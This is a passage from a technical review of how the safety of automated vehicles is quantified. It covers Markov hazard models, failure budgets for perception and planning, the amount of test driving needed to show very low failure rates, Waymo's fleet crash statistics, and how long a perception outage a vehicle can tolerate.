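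The model starts with the vehicle in normal driving. When a hazard arises, perception either recognises it at once or overlooks it. An overlooked hazard may pass by itself, cause an accident, or be recognised late. After recognition in either case, the vehicle returns to normal driving or has an accident. The model also includes a state for false alarms. The vehicle cannot leave the accident state, so the model gives the probability that it has had an accident after a given number of hours.

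Popov and colleagues used HighD to estimate how often hazards occur, only at speeds of 100 to 130 km/h and with the same five-second criterion. They estimated 197.4 hazards per hour of hazard-free driving, or one about every 18 seconds, each lasting about four seconds on average. They had no data on how often a hazard leads to an accident, so they tried ranges of values. The longest period they calculated was 9,100 hours, which is a little over a year of non-stop driving, or roughly a million kilometres.

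If the vehicle responds perfectly to every hazard it recognises immediately, a perception system that overlooks one hazard in 10,000 gives an accident probability of almost 2% over that period. If it overlooks five in 10,000, the probability is about 8%. False alarms and the length of time a hazard stayed overlooked made almost no difference with the values tried.

The result is far worse if the response to a correctly recognised hazard fails once in a million times. Popov and colleagues report an accident probability above 0.8, which may look wrong for such a rare failure. It can be checked by hand. At 197.4 hazards an hour, the vehicle meets about 1.8 million hazards in 9,100 hours:

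197.4 × 9,100 ≈ 1,796,000

Each hazard has a one-in-a-million chance of ending in an accident, so the expected number of accidents is 1.8. With many independent chances, each very small, the probability of no accident is e^(−1.8), or 0.17, and the probability of at least one is 0.83. This calculation slightly overstates the number of hazards, because a new one arises only when no other is present. Including the four seconds that each hazard lasts gives about 160 hazards an hour and lowers the probability of an accident to 0.77. At two failures in a million, the first calculation gives a probability of 0.97.

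The same relationship turns each probability into an MTBF, which makes a comparison with human drivers possible.

| Case | Accident probability over 9,100 hours | Hours between accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Perception overlooks 1 hazard in 10,000 | almost 2% | about 450,000 |
| Human driver, German motorway | 7% | 130,000 |
| Perception overlooks 5 hazards in 10,000 | 8% | about 110,000 |
| Response fails once in a million hazards | above 80% | below 5,700 |

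Popov and colleagues call safety "modest" even when perception misses only one hazard in 10,000, and say the figures compare unfavourably with human accident rates. That seems too harsh against the German motorway figure, since 450,000 hours is more than three times the human MTBF. But 450,000 hours is still less than half of a million-hour target, and it covers only hazards from a car in front.

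To match a human driver, the response could fail only once in more than 20 million hazards. A target of a million hours allows one failure in 160 to 200 million hazards. If an engineer splits that target equally between planning and perception, the response is allowed about one failure in 320 to 400 million hazards, and by Oboril's factor the network is allowed one severe miss in 400,000 hours.

The higher risk from planning in the 2022 results depends on values that Popov and colleagues chose, so it doesn't show that planning matters more than perception. They assume that a hazard recognised late leads to an accident only once or twice in 10,000 cases. Overlooking one hazard in 10,000 therefore adds a risk of about one in 100 million per hazard, while the failing response adds one in a million. If one late recognition in 100 led to an accident, the two risks would be equal. Oboril and colleagues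 assume that a severe miss in a dangerous situation always ends in a crash. The misses they count are more serious, but the gap between one in 10,000 and certainty is large for two models by overlapping teams, and neither team measured the probability it used.

### Adding intersections

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) extended the model to roads with intersections. The extended model has eight states, defined by whether the vehicle is at an intersection or between intersections, whether it is driving faster or slower than 15 metres a second, and whether it has to brake for a hazard. Accidents can occur only in the four states with braking, and count as serious at the higher speed and minor at the lower one. The researchers used recordings of human drivers on multi-lane roads to estimate how often vehicles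 move between states. Seven of the 56 possible moves never occurred in the data, and four others occurred no more than four times each.

In one study, perception overlooked one hazard in 1,000, and the driving policy (the planner and its safety monitors) responded perfectly to every hazard recognised in time. After 9,100 hours, the probability of a serious accident was 0.1% and that of a minor one was 0.12%. In another study, perception was perfect and the driving policy had a failure rate of 10⁻⁵. The probabilities rose to 1.2% and just over 2%, 12 to 17 times as high (the paper's text gives the difference as two orders of magnitude). When both perception and the driving policy could fail, the results fell into two groups according to the driving policy's failure rate, and the other values made little difference within each group.

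As in 2022, this dominance depends on the inputs. Popov and colleagues note that they compare a probability per hazard for perception with a failure rate for the driving policy. The policy's rate is also not comparable with the one-in-a-million figure of the earlier model. If it is a rate per hour spent in a hazard, as the model's other rates suggest, then a policy with a rate of 10⁻⁵ would fail once in about 85 million hazards of four seconds each. It would be far more reliable than the planner that produced accident probabilities above 80%.

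The extension is more informative about where errors matter. In fast driving, the same probability of overlooking a hazard did more harm between intersections than at them, and in slow driving the reverse was true. Popov and colleagues conclude that a developer should first improve perception for fast driving between intersections, then for fast driving at intersections, then for slow driving at intersections. But the model includes only accidents between four-wheeled vehicles. The threshold between slow and fast driving is 15 metres a second (54 km/h), and a car that hits a pedestrian at 50 km/h can easily kill them, so a city with many pedestrians would need a different ranking.

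Popov and colleagues recommend the model for early design, when engineers have to divide allowable failure probabilities between subsystems, and for estimating safety in a new country or in future traffic. They do not offer it as proof that a vehicle is safe. They write that by the time a fleet has driven enough to fill in all the values, its accident record would show how safe the vehicle is more precisely than the model could.

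### Are errors and dangerous situations independent?

Oboril's factor of 0.199 is valid only if the network makes errors as often in dangerous situations as in safe ones. Bad weather is one reason to doubt this. Richter and colleagues note that fog impairs cameras and that rain and snow disturb lidar, and they cite US figures in which weather contributed to 22% of all crashes in 2015. Rain therefore makes hazards more likely and perception worse at the same time. Popov and colleagues concede in both papers that a hazardous environment may be especially challenging for perception.

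The size of the mistake can be worked out. Let s be the share of time spent in dangerous situations, and let r be how many times more often the network errs in them than elsewhere. The share of errors that fall in dangerous situations is then

f = r·s / (r·s + 1 − s)

If r is 1, the errors are independent of the danger and f equals s, or 0.199. If the network errs three times as often in dangerous situations, f rises to 0.43, and if it errs ten times as often, f rises to 0.71. For a vehicle target of a million hours, the allowed number of severe misses per million hours falls from 5 to 2.3 and then to 1.4. It cannot fall below 1, because f cannot exceed 1. In this model, wrongly assuming independence therefore overstates the allowed number by at most a factor of five, provided that the engineers measured the overall error rate on the roads where the vehicle will drive.

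The dependence could also help. Cars close in front are usually easier to detect than distant ones, so r might be below 1. But the possible harm is greater when dangerous situations are rare. If they take up one hour in 10,000, an engineer who assumes independence allows the network 10,000 times as many errors as the vehicle may have crashes. If all those errors happened in dangerous situations, the vehicle could crash 10,000 times as often as its target allows.

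Engineers can avoid the assumption by measuring the network's errors only in dangerous situations. The Markov models already take such a measure as an input, namely the probability of overlooking a hazard when one is present. An average over ordinary driving can't replace it, because hazards may be harder for the network to handle.

*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car driving at constant speed along a straight road on which stationary obstacles sometimes appear. The car brakes fully as soon as its perception system reports an obstacle closer than a set threshold. The expected number of collisions per kilometre is the expected number of obstacles per kilometre multiplied by the probability of hitting a randomly chosen one. This calculation doesn't assume independence, because the probability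 already refers to real encounters. If there is less than one obstacle per 100 km and the car fails to brake in time for fewer than one in 1,000 obstacles, the expected number of collisions is less than one per 100,000 km.

Perception estimates the distance to an obstacle many times a second, so the car gets several chances to detect it. Because errors in successive frames are not independent, Vaicenavicius and colleagues assume the worst case, in which all the frames fail together, instead of multiplying their probabilities. The probability of failure therefore stays at one in 1,000. To show that a car is unsafe, they instead assume that frames fail independently. If the car misses its target even under that optimistic assumption, the result can't be due to an overly cautious analysis.

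Both factors are estimated from limited data, so their uncertainties have to be combined. If engineers are 95% confident of the limit on obstacles per kilometre and 95% confident of the limit on the fraction missed, they can be at least 90% confident of the product. For a target of one collision in a million kilometres, Vaicenavicius and colleagues set both limits at 0.001 and suppose that the true values are half that. For 90% confidence overall and an 80% chance of success in each test, the engineers would need about 16,000 test samples of the perception system and 26,500 km of road on which to count obstacles. Testing the whole car at the same confidence would take about 2.3 million kilometres without a collision.

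The samples must not depend on what the sensors reported. If engineers sampled only the moments when the system detected an obstacle nearby, they would leave out the obstacles it had missed. When a failure requires several shortcomings at once, JRC's guidance also allows manufacturers to split the vehicle's criterion into separately tested parts, but only if the system's architecture establishes "a certain degree of statistical independence" between them.

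Vaicenavicius and colleagues deliberately chose a simple example in which obstacles never move and needless braking does no harm. For more complicated systems, they suggest identifying the conditions that trigger errors and measuring how often those conditions occur. That works if engineers understand the system well enough to name the conditions. For a black-box system, they write that brute-force testing might be the only way to prepare for a rare combination of unfortunate conditions.

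## How can the failure rate be measured, and how much driving does that take?

Engineers measure a failure rate by counting failures over a known number of hours. If a component fails about once in ten hours, a week of driving gives a fair estimate. But hardly any manufacturer can drive long enough before release to check that a component fails less than once in ten million hours. This is true even if we assume the rate is constant, which is generous because the software, roads and mix of weather would have to stay the same throughout the test.

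### The zero-failure rule

A component with a constant failure rate λ gets through T hours without a failure with probability e^(−λT). Suppose engineers want to show that λ is below a limit λ₀, and they drive T hours without a failure. If the true rate were exactly λ₀, they would have been this lucky with probability e^(−λ₀T), and at any higher rate the probability would be smaller still. For 95% confidence, they make T long enough to bring it down to 5%:

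e^(−λ₀T) = 0.05, so T = ln(20) / λ₀ ≈ 3 / λ₀

Demonstrating a limit of one failure in ten million hours takes 30 million failure-free hours, or about 3,400 years of continuous driving. A thousand vehicles driving day and night would need almost three and a half years. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, derive the same rule for kilometres and show that 99.99% confidence raises the multiplier from 3 to 9.2.

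Engineers can also allow some failures, at the price of a longer test.

| Failures allowed during the test | Hours needed to show fewer than one in ten million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30 million |
| 1 | 47 million |
| 2 | 63 million |
| 3 | 78 million |

Engineers have to choose a row of the table before the test starts. Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017) warn in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* that the result is biased if engineers decide when to stop after seeing the failures. A component that meets the limit can still fail the test. If its true failure rate is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30 million hours without a failure. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%.

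A component that passes a test at 95% confidence can be less than 95% likely to meet its limit. Berk and colleagues imagine that only 20 of every 100 systems tested meet the limit, and that 10 of these pass. If the other 80 fall just short, 5% of them, or four, pass by luck. Four of the 14 systems that reach the road are then not safe enough.

For this reason Berk and colleagues prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior (what engineers believed about the rate before the test) and updates it with the test result. With Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice for someone who knows nothing about the rate, 19.2 million failure-free hours give a 95% probability that the rate is below one in ten million. With a flat prior, which also expresses ignorance but treats all rates as equally likely, the requirement is again 30 million hours. Berk and colleagues call Jeffreys' prior conservative,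 but it requires over ten million fewer hours of driving than the flat one.

### Older results on very reliable software

Aviation engineers faced the same problem decades ago. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software that must fail less than once in ten million hours, and in the strictest cases less than once in a billion. By the zero-failure rule, demonstrating the billion-hour limit takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or over 340,000 years. They rejected two possible shortcuts. One was to extrapolate from how quickly debugging reduces the failure rate. The other was to have separate teams write several versions of the program and multiply the versions' failure probabilities, but showing that the versions fail independently would itself take an infeasible amount of testing.

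Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a perfect record says about the future. With a flat prior, a system that has run for T hours without failing has the following probability of surviving another t hours:

P = T / (T + t)

If t equals T, the probability is one half, so a vehicle that has driven a million hours without a failure has an even chance of getting through the next million. To have a 95% chance, it would need 19 million failure-free hours. Strigini and Fenton still believed in 1996 that nobody could soundly demonstrate very high dependability before the software went into operation.

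Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles, so a vehicle must drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 vehicles driving non-stop at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Estimating the rate to within 20% takes about 96 fatalities. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Both distances are much shorter for injuries, because crashes with injuries are far more common than deaths.

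### Where the counts come from

A component's errors are much more frequent than crashes, but engineers have to detect them before they can count them. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) sorts perception tests by what engineers measure, which scenarios they use, and which reference data they compare the results with. The reference data are often the expensive part, because engineers can count a missed pedestrian only if another source shows that the pedestrian was there.

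In a labelled test set, people mark the objects in recorded images by hand. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate the cost of using such a test set to prove that perception is safer than a human driver. In their best case, they start from one death per 250 million kilometres on German roads in 2019 and assume one labelled frame for every ten metres driven. They multiply the number of frames by 3 for the zero-failure rule, by 10 because people will expect more of a machine, and by 2 because perception may use only half of the tolerable risk, which gives 1.5 trillion frames. At 0.775 euros a frame, labelling would cost 1.16 trillion euros, about a third of Germany's economic output that year.

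Their worst case is 23,000 trillion frames. They put its cost at 51,800 trillion euros, but their own factors give ten times that amount. Much of the difference between the two cases comes from factors they call *ad hoc*, such as how much safer than people a machine should be.

Labelled data are much more useful for measuring the intermediate quantities in a budget. By the same rule, engineers need about 3,000 independent encounters without a miss to show that a detector misses fewer than one obstacle in 1,000. This is why the split test of Vaicenavicius and colleagues needed thousands of samples rather than millions of kilometres.

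Other sources of evidence trade realism against cost. *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2018) describes recordings from real traffic as the most realistic if the trips are representative, because they then contain influences on the sensors that nobody thought of. But these recordings also need a reference, from better sensors or from hand labelling. On a proving ground, engineers can repeat a test under controlled rain or light, but only for influences they already know and can measure. In simulation they can drive enormous distances cheaply, but they have to know which effects disturb the sensors, reproduce them accurately and prove that they have done so.

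### Why a test-set error rate may not carry over

*Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) lists several reasons why a failure rate measured on a test set may be wrong on the road. The set may be biased or unbalanced, may not represent the places where the vehicle will drive, and may contain few of the critical scenarios. ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, requires the data to approximate the real world, but according to Sahu and Carlan it gives no practical guidance on how to collect such data.

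Their remedy is to search for the inputs that a network handles badly and add them to the set. They tried it on a stop-sign recogniser and on a network that finds railway track in images, and both networks' scores fell. The extended set is better for finding defects. It is no better for measuring a failure rate, because it now contains more hard cases than the road does. Engineers can correct for this if they know how often each kind of case occurs. Berk and colleagues (2017) do so for weather, by weighting the error rate in each condition by its share of driving time:

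λ = p(sun)·λ(sun) + p(rain)·λ(rain) + p(snow)·λ(snow) + p(cloud)·λ(cloud)

In their example, snow takes up 5% of the time, so 960,000 of the 19.2 million test hours must be in snow. The correction works only for conditions that someone has listed.

A set of unrelated images also cannot show whether errors persist from frame to frame, which made a large difference in Salay and colleagues' left-turn example. In test drives, Berk and colleagues therefore count each run of consecutive errors of at least a chosen length as one event. Separate runs are far enough apart for the Poisson formula to apply, even though consecutive measurements are not independent.

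The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company developing camera-based systems for aircraft, tried to use mathematics to link a network's performance in development to its performance in operation. Their two reports, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (2020) and its sequel (2021), take as examples a network that finds the runway for landing and one that detects other aircraft. The reports use generalisation bounds, which are theorems that limit how far a network's error rate on new inputs can exceed its error rate on the development data. If the bound were tight enough, engineers could use the resulting limit on the error rate as a probability of failure in a safety assessment.

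The simplest such bound, for a finished network and n independent test images, shows why this is difficult. With 95% confidence,

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √( ln(20) / 2n )

For a million images the last term is 0.12%. At ten images a second, that allows up to 44 wrong images an hour, even if the network got every test image right. For a perfect score, the zero-failure rule gives a much lower limit of three in a million, because the general bound has to hold for any error rate. Bounds that use the training data must also allow for the network's capacity to memorise them, and for large networks many of these bounds exceed 100%, which makes them uninformative. All of these bounds assume that the development data come from the same distribution as the inputs in service, so they can't correct for an unrepresentative test set. Engineers must argue separately that their data match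 the intended operation.

### Estimating error rates without a reference truth

A fleet records far more driving than people can label. In *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information*, Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2019) proposed estimating error rates without labels, from the disagreements between sensors that cover the same area. Suppose a radar and a lidar both report an object in 10,000 time steps, and the camera reports nothing in 100 of them. If false alarms are rare, an object was present in almost all of those steps, so the camera probably misses about 1% of objects.

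The full method treats the truth as an unknown and fits all the sensors at once. At each time step, an object is present in a chosen area with probability q. Sensor i reports an object with probability dᵢ if one is present, and with probability fᵢ if none is. If the sensors err independently, three sensors all report an object with probability

P(yes, yes, yes) = q·d₁·d₂·d₃ + (1 − q)·f₁·f₂·f₃

The other combinations of yes and no have similar formulas. Three sensors produce eight combinations, whose frequencies add up to one, so the recordings supply seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: q, three detection probabilities and three false-alarm probabilities. Engineers can look for the values that best reproduce the observed frequencies without knowing whether any particular object was real.

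The difficulty is that the sensors' errors may be dependent. Suppose fog hides 1% of objects from all three sensors, and each sensor independently misses 1% of the rest. All three then miss 1% of objects together, and in the recordings those moments look exactly like an empty road. A model that assumes independence would put each sensor's miss rate at 1% instead of 2%, and the chance of a joint miss at one in a million, which is 10,000 times too low. Berk and colleagues include extra parameters for dependence between the sensors, and their 2018 summary says the method finds the correct rates as long as the dependence model is adequate. With three sensors, the data leave no spare frequencies to determine those parameters. Five sensors supply 31 independent frequencies for 11 basic unknowns, but an object that all five miss still looks like an empty road.

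*Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities without Ground Truth* (Kryda, Berk and colleagues, 2021) tested the method on real data from an area that five sensors could all observe, using a high-resolution lidar and human labels as ground truth. The estimates were of the right order of magnitude but not exact. *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (Kryda, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a public Waymo dataset and obtained close estimates, but the results were not robust to different parameter settings. A several-fold error matters when a failure budget is tight, so the method seems better suited to spotting a sensor that performs far worse than expected than to proving that one meets its limit.

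### Starting from prior knowledge

The zero-failure rule leaves out everything engineers knew before the test. They could include that knowledge in a prior, but few could defend the exact shape of a probability distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao, Strigini and colleagues have applied to autonomous vehicles, requires only a partial statement of belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is at or below some very low value ε. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

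After a failure-free test, the least favourable prior places the whole 90% exactly at ε and the remaining 10% just above the limit λ₀. Writing θ for the initial confidence, the probability that the component meets its limit after T failure-free hours is

θ·e^(−εT) / ( θ·e^(−εT) + (1 − θ)·e^(−λ₀T) )

The driving needed to reach 95% depends strongly on θ when the limit is one failure in ten million hours and ε is one in 100 million.

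| Initial confidence that the rate is at most one in 100 million hours | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 33 million |
| 80% | 17 million |
| 90% | 8 million |
| 94% | 2 million |

The saving is large only for engineers who were already nearly convinced, and at 50% prior confidence there is none. For conventional software, some of that confidence might come from proofs or a long record with similar products, but it is hard to say what could justify 90% confidence, before the first test drive, that a neural network achieves one failure per 100 million hours. The method at least shows how much of the final claim rests on belief, and it prevents engineers from accidentally choosing a prior that makes the result look better than it should.

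### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are much more common than crashes, and engineers can estimate the crash rate from them using extreme value theory. Hydrologists use this branch of statistics to estimate a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels. Engineers choose a measure of danger, such as the braking a vehicle needs to avoid a crash as a share of the braking it has available. At 100%, a crash is unavoidable. They then fit a curve to the highest values in their recordings and extend it to 100%.

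Suppose, using invented numbers, that in 10,000 hours of driving the value exceeds 50% a hundred times and 60% ten times. If each further step of ten percentage points is also ten times rarer, the value reaches 100%, meaning a crash, once in ten million hours, which is a thousand times longer than the fleet has driven. But this estimate depends heavily on the ten events above 60%. Chance alone could easily have produced five or fifteen instead, and the same calculation would then give one crash in 320 million hours or one in 1.3 million, respectively.

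The extrapolation also assumes that crashes are near misses that went slightly further, so it can miss the failures that matter most for a learned component. The assumption is plausible for a vehicle that detects the car ahead and brakes a little late. But a vehicle whose network never detects the car may hit it at full speed without any history of hard braking. If the danger measure comes from the vehicle's own perception, the undetected car doesn't appear in the data at all.

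### Accelerated simulation

A simulator does not need to spend most of its time on uneventful driving. Suppose a lorry drops its load in front of the vehicle once in 100,000 hours. Engineers can simulate the scene a million times, and if the vehicle hits the load 50 times, they estimate a crash rate of

1/100,000 × 50/1,000,000 = 5 in 10 billion hours

If a type of crash happens about once every 2 billion hours of ordinary driving, observing 50 of them would take about 100 billion hours. Engineers can apply importance sampling to a whole traffic simulation by making other drivers behave dangerously more often than they really do, then giving each crash less weight to compensate.

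The speed-up doesn't make the inputs more accurate. The figure of once in 100,000 hours has to come from real roads, and if it is ten times too low, so is the estimated crash rate. The total also omits any hazard that nobody included. The 50 crashes are only as realistic as the simulated sensor data. A planner that works from a list of objects is easier to test this way than a neural network that processes camera images, because the network's errors may depend on details of glare or wet paint that the simulator does not reproduce.

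### What driverless fleets have recorded

A fleet in service accumulates the driving that a test programme could not. Waymo reports 271 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, with smaller shares in Austin and Atlanta. It also reports 841 fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. Waymo gives only percentages and differences for these comparisons, but approximate totals can be calculated from them.

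| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,026 | 185 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed | 435 | 78 | 82% |
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Three serious crashes are few enough for chance to matter. By the Poisson interval for three events, the reduction is probably between 85% and 99%, before allowing for any error in the human benchmark. If the vehicles averaged 30 miles an hour, they drove for about nine million hours, or three million hours per serious crash. Testing the EU's example limit of one death in ten million hours would take 30 million hours even with no deaths, and the fleet has driven less than a third of that. At the recent pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, reaching that total would take a little over three more years, and Waymo would certainly change the software in that time.

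The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo and human drivers, using about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, very close to the company's own figure. Its overall crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. A fleet-wide average therefore depends on where the fleet drives most.

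IIHS first had to decide which crashes to count. Companies must report even minor contact to the federal government, while human drivers rarely report a scraped bumper. IIHS judged that only 22% of 736 reported crashes involving automated vehicles would normally have been reported to police. It could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because other companies don't have to publish their driverless mileage.

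Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports several criticisms. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, says current reporting is too poor to monitor a large expansion. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that dashboards of totals can serve as publicity and play down rare cases. Other critics object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. This objection matters for deciding how much credit the driving software deserves, but less for a budget with an absolute limit. Quartz (2026) adds that the vehicles drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, so the figures don't apply to other roads.

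### Why a crash rate does not reveal component rates

Berk and colleagues (2018) approximate the vehicle's failure rate as a sum:

λ(vehicle) ≈ λ(perception) + λ(planning) + λ(actuation)

Each term counts only the failures that lead to an accident. A fleet's crash record gives only the total, which is not enough to determine three separate terms. The total is still an upper limit on each term, because no component can cause more crashes than the vehicle has. For Waymo, even the total is uncertain, because the company counts crashes regardless of fault and some of the three serious ones may have had nothing to do with its software.

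The crash record gives no such ceiling for failures that the rest of the vehicle corrected. Suppose one network has a severe miss every 1,000 hours, and a second channel catches all but one in 1,000 of them. Another network has a severe miss every 100,000 hours, and its second channel catches nine out of ten. Both vehicles have one uncaught miss per million hours, so their crash records would look the same. If the second channel broke down in both, the first vehicle would have 100 times as many uncaught misses. To tell the two apart, engineers need the manufacturer's logs of every miss that the second channel caught, which outsiders rarely see.

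## How long can a component be wrong before the vehicle is in danger?

A component can be wrong for as long as the vehicle still has time to respond once the output is right again. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle on a motorway, that may be little more than a second. An error rate doesn't show whether each error ends within that limit, because many short errors and a few long ones can produce the same rate.

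In an example from Oboril and colleagues, two networks each process 1,000 consecutive frames. One misses an object for 500 frames in a row and the other has 100 separate misses of five frames each, so both have an error rate of 0.5 per frame. At ten frames a second, the long miss lasts 50 seconds, in which a car on a motorway travels well over a kilometre, while each short miss lasts half a second.

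When Oboril and colleagues tested the PointPillars detector, the three severe misses lasted 1.1 seconds on average (17 frames in total, at five frames a second). They do not give the individual lengths, which could have been six, six and five frames, or 15 frames (three seconds) for one miss and a single frame for each of the others.

### The tolerable outage time

At 130 km/h, a car covers 36.1 metres a second. Suppose its sensors can pick out a stationary obstacle from 150 metres away, and that the car responds after 0.5 seconds and then brakes at 8 m/s². It travels 18 metres before the brakes act and 81.5 metres while braking, so it has to detect the obstacle from at least 99.5 metres away. That leaves 50.5 metres, which the car covers in 1.4 seconds. If perception misses the obstacle for longer than that after it comes into range, braking can no longer prevent a collision.

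In general, for a sensor range R, a speed v, a response time ρ and a braking rate b, the tolerable outage time is

τ = R/v − ρ − v/(2b)

A higher speed reduces τ because the car reaches the obstacle sooner and needs longer to stop. The table keeps the range at 150 metres and adds a wet road, where the car can brake at only 5 m/s².

| Speed (km/h) | Tolerable outage, dry road | Tolerable outage, wet road |
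|---|---|---|
| 80 | 4.9 s | 4.0 s |
| 100 | 3.2 s | 2.1 s |
| 130 | 1.4 s | 0.04 s |
| 150 | 0.5 s | none |

At 130 km/h on the wet road, perception would have to detect every obstacle almost as soon as it came into range. Slowing to 100 km/h gives the car two seconds to spare, so limiting speed in the rain can add as much time to the failure budget as a better network.

An outage that is only slightly too long can do serious harm. At 130 km/h on the dry road, an outage of 1.5 seconds ends in a collision at about 28 km/h, and one of two seconds ends in a collision at 67 km/h. Oboril and colleagues set the threshold for a severe collision at 30 km/h. By that threshold, the shortest outage that causes a severe collision is only about a tenth of a second longer than the shortest that causes any collision.

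### The fault-tolerant time interval

ISO 26262 defines a similar quantity, the fault-tolerant time interval, as the shortest time between a fault and a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. Engineers have to design the safety mechanism to detect the fault and react to it within that interval.

In the motorway example, engineers could define the hazardous event as the moment when full braking can no longer prevent the collision. On the dry road, that moment comes 1.9 seconds after the obstacle enters sensor range. The response takes 0.5 seconds, which leaves the same 1.4 seconds for the network to detect the obstacle or for another part of the vehicle to detect that the network has missed it.

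Engineers have to adjust how they measure the interval between a fault and danger when the component is learned. When a chip breaks, the interval starts at the break. A network's fault is a flaw in its training that has been there since the software's release, so engineers have to measure from the first wrong output that matters. A network may also find an obstacle, lose it and find it again. Engineers then need to know whether to add together the separate periods in which it missed the obstacle.

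### How often outages last too long

If outages begin at a rate λ and D is the length of an outage, the rate of dangerous outages is

λ(dangerous) = λ · P(D > τ)

When τ is 1.4 seconds, one-second outages are not dangerous, but hour-long outages are. A dangerous outage leads to a crash only if there is an obstacle to hit, so engineers still have to multiply the rate of dangerous outages by the probability of meeting an obstacle during one.

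The published total for PointPillars is 17 frames over three misses, which limits the possible values of P(D > τ). At five frames a second, a miss longer than 1.4 seconds takes at least eight frames, so at most two of the three misses were that long, and possibly none. This comparison only illustrates the method, because the 1.4 seconds applies to motorway driving and the Lyft recordings were not made on a motorway. Oboril and colleagues also counted only frames in which the object was already closer than the required distance. At that range, a car approaching a stationary vehicle may have no time to spare.

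Measuring P(D > τ) takes many outages. By the zero-failure rule, engineers need about 3,000 outages, none longer than τ, to show that fewer than one in 1,000 lasts that long. At two outages an hour, that takes 1,500 hours of recordings with a reference truth. A better network needs more recordings, and at one outage per 100 hours the total would be 300,000 hours. Engineers are therefore tempted to calculate the share of long outages from the error rate per frame, which is much easier to measure.

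### Why frames cannot be treated as independent

That calculation is badly wrong if it treats frames as independent. A two-state Markov model, in which the network either detects an object or misses it, shows the size of the error. Suppose the network processes ten frames a second and misses an object in 1% of the frames where it is in view, and that each miss continues into the next frame with probability 0.9.

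An hour contains 36,000 frames, so there are 360 missed frames. A run of misses ends after each frame with probability 0.1, which makes the average run ten frames long, and the 360 missed frames therefore form 36 runs. A run reaches ten frames, or one second, if it continues nine times:

36 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 14 runs an hour

If the frames were independent, with the same 1% of misses, ten misses in a row would occur about once in 300 billion years.

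All the rows below have the same error rate of 1% per frame.

| Probability that a miss continues | Average run | Runs per hour | Runs of 1 s or more per hour | Runs of 3 s or more per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (independent frames) | 0.1 s | 356 | practically none | practically none |
| 0.5 | 0.2 s | 180 | 0.35 | practically none |
| 0.8 | 0.5 s | 72 | 9.7 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 1 s | 36 | 14 | 1.7 |
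| 0.95 | 2 s | 18 | 11 | 4.1 |
| 0.99 | 10 s | 3.6 | 3.3 | 2.7 |

Which network is worst depends on how long an error the vehicle can tolerate. If it can tolerate errors lasting less than a second, a continuation probability of 0.9 produces the largest number of dangerous runs. If it can tolerate errors lasting less than three seconds, 0.95 is worse than 0.9, even though it produces only half as many runs in total.

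A model with a single continuation probability can still underestimate how often long outages occur. Suppose one run of missed frames in 100 has a persistent cause, such as an unusual trailer that the network doesn't recognise, and continues with probability 0.99 instead of 0.9. The share of missed frames rises only from 1% to 1.09%, but runs of ten seconds or more go from one in about 940 hours to one in 7.5 hours. An engineer who fits the model to the average run length would fail to predict almost all of these long runs, so it seems safer to measure them directly, or at least to model different causes separately.

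### Perception error models

The two-state chain is a very simple perception error model, a statistical stand-in for the perception system in simulations. *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (Hawasly, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2022) explains why developers use such models. Testing a real detector in simulation requires generating every camera image or lidar scan in detail and running a large neural network on it. An error model needs only a much simpler simulator, which supplies the true positions of the objects. The model turns these into the kind of faulty object list that the detector would have produced. The planner receives this list, the vehicle moves, and the simulator calculates the next positions.

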